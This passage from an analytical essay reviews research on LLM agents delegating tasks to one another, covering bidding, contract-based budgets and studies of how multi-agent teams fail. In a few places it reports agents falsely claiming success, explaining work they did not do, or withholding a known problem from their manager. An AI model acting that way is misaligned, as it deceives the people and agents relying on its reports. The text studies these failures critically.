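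In 239 simulated runs, costs fell by an average of 41.8 percent. The reduction was 70.9 percent with 5 clients and 10 contractors, but 35.4 percent with 50 clients and 100 contractors. The runs used no language models. Formulas generated the tasks, prices and completion times, and the contractors were always honest and reliable. The published results also conflict on one-day runs, for which a table gives a saving of 27.1 percent and the text gives zero.

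Bhatt and colleagues then tried 240 financial tasks with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the contractors. They report that costs fell by 20.3 percent with random exploration and by 1.9 percent without it. These savings are impossible at the prices they list. A task cost $0.00002 to do locally, and the cheapest contractor charged $0.80. Doing all 240 tasks locally would have cost about half a cent, while outsourcing the reported 11.4 percent of them would have cost at least $21.

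The client outsourced the same share of tasks as it assigned at random, so its cost comparison apparently never led it to outsource anything. That was the right decision at these prices. The trial therefore doesn't show that LLM agents can save money by outsourcing.

### Agent Contracts: dividing a budget

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) is about how many resources a contractor may use once it has a task. It begins with an incident from late 2025, in which two agents in a four-agent research system spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. The team discovered the loop when a bill for $47,000 arrived.

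Their contract has seven parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | A code repository and the number of a proposed change |
| Output | A list of problems, with at least 80 percent correctly identified |
| Skills | The tools the agent may use, which might exclude payments |
| Resources | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 |
| Time | A starting time and a maximum duration |
| Success criteria | Conditions with weights, and the total needed to succeed |
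| Termination conditions | An exhausted budget, an expired time limit, a cancellation or a serious error |

Suppose passing the tests counts for 0.6, passing a review for 0.3 and correct formatting for 0.1, and the contract requires a total of 0.8. Code then has to pass both the tests and the review to fulfil the contract, however it is formatted, and someone still has to decide whether it passed the review.

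When a contractor subcontracts, the budgets it gives out can't add up to more than its own. For example, a contractor with 100,000 tokens might keep 10 percent in reserve and divide the rest among three subtasks by expected difficulty. If the ratio is 3:2:1, they get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 tokens. If the first subcontractor uses only 35,000, the unused 10,000 goes into the reserve for others to use. The manager can also divide the budget equally. Another option is to let contractors request amounts, which is the closest the design comes to bidding, with caps to discourage excessive requests.

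A shared token budget limits the whole tree of agents, unlike a separate limit for each agent. It would also stop a task that kept returning to its first manager, because every agent in the loop would use the same budget. But a model call's token count is known only after the call ends, so one call can exceed the limit.

Ye and Tan tested the design with real models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In the first test, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, on 70 problems:

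| | With a contract | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum rounds of revision | 3 | 6 |
| Token limit | 50,000 | None |
| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Problems solved | 37 | 42 |

Token use with contracts varied so little that no run can have come close to the 50,000-token limit, so the 90 percent saving must have come from the limit on rounds or from prompts that stated the remaining budget. The difference of five solved problems could be chance, but a test of this size can't rule out a real drop in performance.

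In a second test, a chain of three agents worked on 50 research topics. The program checked the budgets before the work began, so they never added up to more than the total. One agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. The quality of the reports varied much less with contracts, but most of that difference came from one very bad run without them. The test had only one level of delegation, so it didn't show how well the budget rule works in a deeper tree.

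In a third test, on 50 logic puzzles, the success rate was 70 percent with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning, and 86 percent with a 90-second limit and moderate reasoning. A manager could use such figures to decide whether more time and reasoning are worth the money.

### The classical assumptions

The contract net relied on several conditions that LLM agents meet only in part:

| Assumption | Subagents started by an orchestrator | Agents with different owners |
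|---|---|---|
| A common language with fixed meaning | Common language, but flexible meanings | The same, with standard formats for some information |
| Stable and distinct abilities | Often the same model with different tools or instructions | Distinct, but an owner can change the model |
| Scarce idle nodes | Mostly replaced by limits on money and simultaneous agents | Possible, if an agent has limited capacity |
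| Lasting identities that penalties can reach | Usually absent | Possible through the owner |
| Visible completion | The end of the work is visible, but errors may not be | The same, with less access to the work itself |

**Language.** LLM agents can exchange tasks in ordinary English, without the vocabulary that Smith's users had to define for each new problem. But a manager that asks for a "thorough review" may get one that covers security and ignores speed, because the contractor interpreted the phrase differently. Somebody can define measurable success criteria to restore some of the fixed meaning.

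**Abilities.** By default, general-purpose subagents in Claude Code and subagents in Codex run on their parent's model. The user or developer chose most of the remaining differences. For example, Claude Code's Explore subagent can read files but not edit them, and the orchestrator doesn't need a bid to learn this. When agents have separate owners, an agent's track record may become misleading if its owner replaces its model without changing the agent's name.

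**Scarcity.** An orchestrator that can start a new agent on demand has little need to search for an idle one. If it has 20 tasks and a cap of eight subagents, 12 tasks must wait, but each can take any slot that opens. Choosing which tasks to pursue, the other part of Smith's connection problem, is still difficult because tokens used on a pointless task are unavailable for a useful one.

**Identity.** Ye and Tan point out that LLM agents typically exist for only one task, so penalizing them afterwards is pointless. Their system stops an agent that exceeds its budget and holds the orchestrator accountable for how it divided the resources. Claude Code can give a type of subagent a directory of notes that lasts between conversations. This preserves what the subagent has learned, but gives it nothing that a penalty could take away. The agent's owner therefore has to bear any penalty, and could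 be required to leave a deposit.

**Completion.** An A2A task marked *completed* or a subagent's summary shows that the contractor considers its work finished. A manager can't treat either as proof of success, because agents can claim success falsely, as they did in Advani's study. Smith's managers had the same difficulty with wrong answers that looked right, but an LLM contractor can also write a convincing explanation of work it didn't do.

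### When bidding is worth its cost

Suppose an orchestrator asks five copies of one model, with the same tools and instructions, to bid on a task by estimating how likely they are to complete it. All five are equally likely to succeed, so any differences between their bids are random, and choosing the highest bid does not improve the odds of success.

Bidding also uses tokens. Suppose five agents bid on a task, the task description is 2,000 tokens long and each bid is 300. Compared with a directed award, bidding uses 11,000 more tokens, because the four losing bidders read 8,000, all five bidders write 1,500 and the manager reads 1,500. This would add more than half to the tokens used by a 20,000-token job, but only about 1 percent to those used by a million-token job. If bidding finds a contractor that needs 20 percent fewer tokens, it saves tokens overall on jobs above 55,000 tokens, but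 it can't find a better contractor when the bidders are identical copies.

The main argument for letting copies bid is that they can differ in what they have already done. One may have just read the files that a new task concerns, while another would have to start from the beginning. But an orchestrator that assigned the earlier work can often identify the right copy from its own records. A reply before the work starts can also reveal that a task is unclear, but the orchestrator can find this out without an auction by asking one contractor for its questions.

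Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that negotiation should be as central to coordinating agents as scheduling is to conventional computing. He reasons that designers can't fully specify an agent's actions in advance because the agent works them out while it runs. This is a good reason to let agents discuss a task, but it doesn't require competition among agents that one orchestrator controls. Foster also compares agents with earlier networks in which separate institutions shared computers while keeping control of their own. Bidding is easier to justify in such networks because no single manager can see everyone's costs and capacity.

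Having different models to choose from is a weaker reason to hold an auction than it may seem. In Fradkin and Krishnan's trial, bidding among six models did not clearly do better or worse than direct assignment, but the models had similar success rates, so there was little to gain from choosing well. If success rates differed more, a manager might still do better by consulting past results and published prices than by asking for bids.

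The value of a bid depends on what the manager can't find out more cheaply:

| Difference between contractors | What a bid can add | A cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| Models | An estimate for this particular task | Past results on similar tasks |
| Tools | Whether the agent's tools suit an unusual task | An Agent Card |
| Owners | The current price and spare capacity | Published prices, if the owner keeps them up to date |
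| Private data | How much relevant data the agent has | Often none |

Bidding among LLM agents makes the most sense when each agent has private data. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a drug causes dizziness in patients over 80, and three hospitals each have an agent with access to their own records. The hospitals can't share those records, but each agent can count the relevant patients and bid "412 patients, results by Thursday, $40". The researcher's agent can then choose the hospital with enough cases, or hire all three. The bidder can look up the number of patients, just as node 42 could look up its list of sensors, so this part of the bid doesn't depend on the agent's confidence in its own ability.

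## What experiments show when LLM agents delegate to one another

Smith and Davis expected delegation to work best when a job divides into fairly independent parts. Experiments with LLM agents support this, and they also show how teams lose requirements and accept bad results. Most of these experiments tested only one level of delegation.

### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total number of iterations. The three main types of team were:

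- **Independent:** three agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator gives work to three subagents and checks their results, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralized:** three agents discuss the task for three rounds and try to agree.

A fourth type, the hybrid team, has an orchestrator but also lets the subagents talk to one another. The centralized team is closest to a manager with three contractors, and its subagents didn't start agents of their own.

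The table gives the average success rates on five of the task sets:

| Task set | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
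| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, single agents completed 34.4 percent of tasks and centralized teams completed 27.8 percent. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per model for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, so small differences on those two benchmarks could be due to chance.

The largest gain and the largest losses fit Smith's condition. In a financial task, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent can make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs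 didn't need separate agents, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

The fixed budget probably made the losses worse, because an agent in a team had fewer iterations than a single agent in which to recover from a mistake. A product that gives each subagent a full budget might have smaller losses on such tasks, but would cost more.

Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust result and put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45 percent. This is a tendency rather than a strict limit, since decentralized teams gained slightly on WorkBench, where single agents completed 63 percent of tasks.

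### How much errors grow

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't measure how much more often teams fail. In PlanCraft, a single agent already fails 43 percent of the time, so a team could not fail 17 times as often.

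A second measure does compare failure rates:

task-level error growth = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

For centralized teams, this ratio is about 1.7 (71.8 / 43.2) in PlanCraft and about 0.6 (36.9 / 65.1) in financial analysis. Kim and colleagues give typical values of 1.1 to 1.3.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives an upper limit for this kind of ratio. Like the earlier calculation for a tree of 13 agents, it assumes that errors are independent and that any uncorrected error ruins the job. Under these assumptions, a job divided among *n* agents fails at most *n* times as often as a single agent, so the limit for a team of three is 3.

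The log-based figures are weak evidence that a checking manager helps. Kim and colleagues used one value for each type of team across all six task sets, and it didn't significantly predict success on its own after they accounted for other measures. Their counts of specific errors are more informative. Single agents omitted information established earlier in the task in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases. The rate was 24.1 percent for independent teams but 8.3 percent for centralized ones, where the orchestrator could restore the missing information, so an extra level of delegation doesn't always lose information.

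### Kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 kinds. Six experts examined runs from seven multi-agent systems, and a language model then applied the resulting categories to 1,642 runs. The tasks included programming and mathematics, and the models came from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families.

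| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not knowing when to stop, disobeying the task's requirements |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting from the task, not asking for clarification |
| Checking of results | 24% | Checking wrongly, checking too little or not at all, stopping too early |

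*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches these categories to three places where a designer can add checks: the instructions given to each agent, the hand-offs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the joint result.

The first category includes both badly specified tasks and cases where an agent ignores a clear requirement from its manager. In the second category, an agent that decides on one action and takes another would probably make the same mistake working alone. The shares therefore show where teams fail, but not how many of the failures delegation caused.

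Missing or faulty checks make up about a quarter of the failures and let other mistakes through. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that runs with errors often finish without a technical error message.

### How a requirement disappears

Cemri and colleagues describe a case involving ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company. A user asked for a word-guessing game that did not use a fixed word bank, but the finished program used one.

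A comparison of the request with the program shows that the requirement was lost, but not where. The following sequence is one possibility:

| Stage | Instruction or result |
|---|---|
| User's request | A word game with a new word each day and no fixed word bank |
| Design | A word game with a new word each day |
| Programming | A game that picks each day's word from a list |
| Testing | The game runs and the word changes each day |

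In this version, the designer dropped the requirement, and the programmer and tester both followed the design. No later agent could notice the omission without seeing the original request. The programmer may instead have received the requirement and ignored it. Passing on the full request would help only in the first case, while checking the finished program against the request could catch the mistake in both.

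A contractor can also fail to pass information to its manager. In another case, a supervisor told a Phone Agent to log in with an email address as the username. The Phone Agent had found that the username should be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and didn't report the problem. The supervisor didn't ask, and the task failed. A contractor could send such a correction in one of Smith's interim reports, but it has to recognize that its manager needs it.

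Agents later in a pipeline can also treat weak evidence as established. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that estimated the probability of an event. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the pipeline gave a confident answer. In another case in the paper, agents criticized one another's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

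### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

A principal that wants to know which agent caused a failure can examine the log of the agents' messages and actions. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could identify the responsible agent from such a log. They collected 184 failures from 127 agent systems. Three experts identified the decisive error in each failure, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

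This was difficult even for people. The experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their first answers. They then discussed these cases until they agreed.

GPT-4o tried to find the same agent and step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without access to the correct answer to the task:

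| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The method that found the right agent most often found the right step less often than guessing would. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. Reasoning models also did poorly on the hand-built system's logs, where OpenAI's o1 found the right step in at most 13.8 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in at most 6.9 percent.

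The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. For the hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. That could help a developer decide which agent to improve, but it isn't reliable enough for a principal to determine which agent caused a particular failure.

Zhang and colleagues' rule selects the agent whose decisive mistake came first. Applying the rule correctly wouldn't settle who is liable, because liability also depends on each agent's duties, and a later agent may have broken one of its own.

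Researchers have since changed the data and the scoring. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models. It scores a ranking of possible failure steps instead of a single choice, because people can reasonably disagree about some of them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) still measures whether a model identifies the right agent and the right step, but uses a new set of failures. The results therefore can't be compared directly with the 14.2 percent, and they don't show how much better newer models would do on Zhang and colleagues' logs.

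Better records might help more than a better judge. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), most methods for diagnosing agent teams use the log without an explicit record of which agents could communicate with one another. A judge with that information could rule out any agent whose output never reached the part that failed. Another approach, AgenTracer, trains a small model on runs in which researchers deliberately introduced a fault, so the cause is known.

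### How deep the tested chains were

These experiments say little about contractors that decide to subcontract:

| Experiment | How the work moved | Who decided on further hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' centralized teams | From an orchestrator to three subagents | Nobody, since there was one level |
| Zhang and colleagues' hand-built system | From an orchestrator to four specialists | Nobody, since there was one level |
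| ChatDev, in Cemri and colleagues' study | Through several roles in a fixed order | The system's designers |
| The forecasting pipeline | Through several stages in a fixed order | The system's designers |

ChatDev and the forecasting pipeline involve several hand-offs, but neither compares a short chain with a longer one on the same job, so they don't show the rate at which requirements are lost. If each hand-off preserved a requirement 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the requirement would survive three hand-offs 86 percent of the time. The actual survival rate could be higher if each agent also received the original request, or lower if every agent tended to drop the same minor details.

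The cost of deeper chains is similarly uncertain. Kim and colleagues' single agents took 7.2 turns per task on average, compared with 27.7 for centralized teams and 44.3 for hybrid ones. They fitted this formula for the number of turns with *n* agents:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, but these teams are much larger than the ones it was based on. It also combines teams that communicate in different ways, and it accounts for the number of agents but not the number of levels of delegation. In a contract tree, an agent exchanges messages mainly with its own manager and contractors, so the number of turns might grow more slowly.

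If each subagent ran a centralized team of its own, and each level multiplied the turns by the same factor of 3.8, the job would take about 15 times as many turns as it takes a single agent. To test this, researchers would need to give the same job to trees of agents of different depths and record how many turns each tree takes and which requirements reach the agents at the bottom.

### Whether better models will remove these failures

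Many of these results come from older models. Zhang and colleagues ran their automatically generated systems on GPT-4o, and Cemri and colleagues ran their experiments in the same period. A stronger model might follow instructions more closely, notice a missing requirement or check a result properly.

Kim and colleagues' tests of three later models on BrowseComp-Plus give this objection some support:

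| Model | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% |

With the earlier models, independent teams did about a third worse than single agents on these tasks. That loss remained for GPT-5.2 but not for the two Gemini models. Centralized teams, which had barely differed from single agents before, now did better than them with all three models. With only 100 tasks, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but the 14-point gain for Gemini 3.0 Flash is less likely to be. All three models now have successors.

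Kim and colleagues tested the three new models only on web research, so the newer results don't show whether the planning losses have disappeared. The results do weaken the claim that the best arrangement can be predicted in advance. Kim and colleagues' formula correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 percent of the earlier cases held back for testing, but for all three new models it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best.

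A team may need a strong model in both the manager and contractor roles. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralized teams with GPT-5 as the orchestrator and the smaller GPT-5 nano as subagents solved 19 percent of the tasks. With the roles reversed, they solved 21 percent. Teams with GPT-5 in every role solved 34 percent, so in this test using the weaker model as the manager lowered the score about as much as using it for the contractors.

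Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't be enough, and Foster argues that recurring agent failures are symptoms of missing structure rather than isolated defects. The argument is strongest for failures caused by missing information. If the designer leaves out the ban on a fixed word bank, even an excellent programmer can't obey it without seeing the original request or asking about it. In Cemri and colleagues' data, about 15 percent of failures involved lost history, restarted conversations, withheld or ignored information, or a failure to ask for clarification.

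That share is only a rough guide. With a better model, the agents might ask more questions, which would prevent some of these failures without any change to the system. Failures outside this group could also begin with missing information, as when a tester approves a program after checking it against an incomplete design.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving every agent the original request in one version and only its manager's instructions in the other. If stronger models did equally well in both versions, model weakness would be the better explanation. If they still did worse without the original request, the system would need a way to pass on the principal's requirements without relying on each manager's summary.
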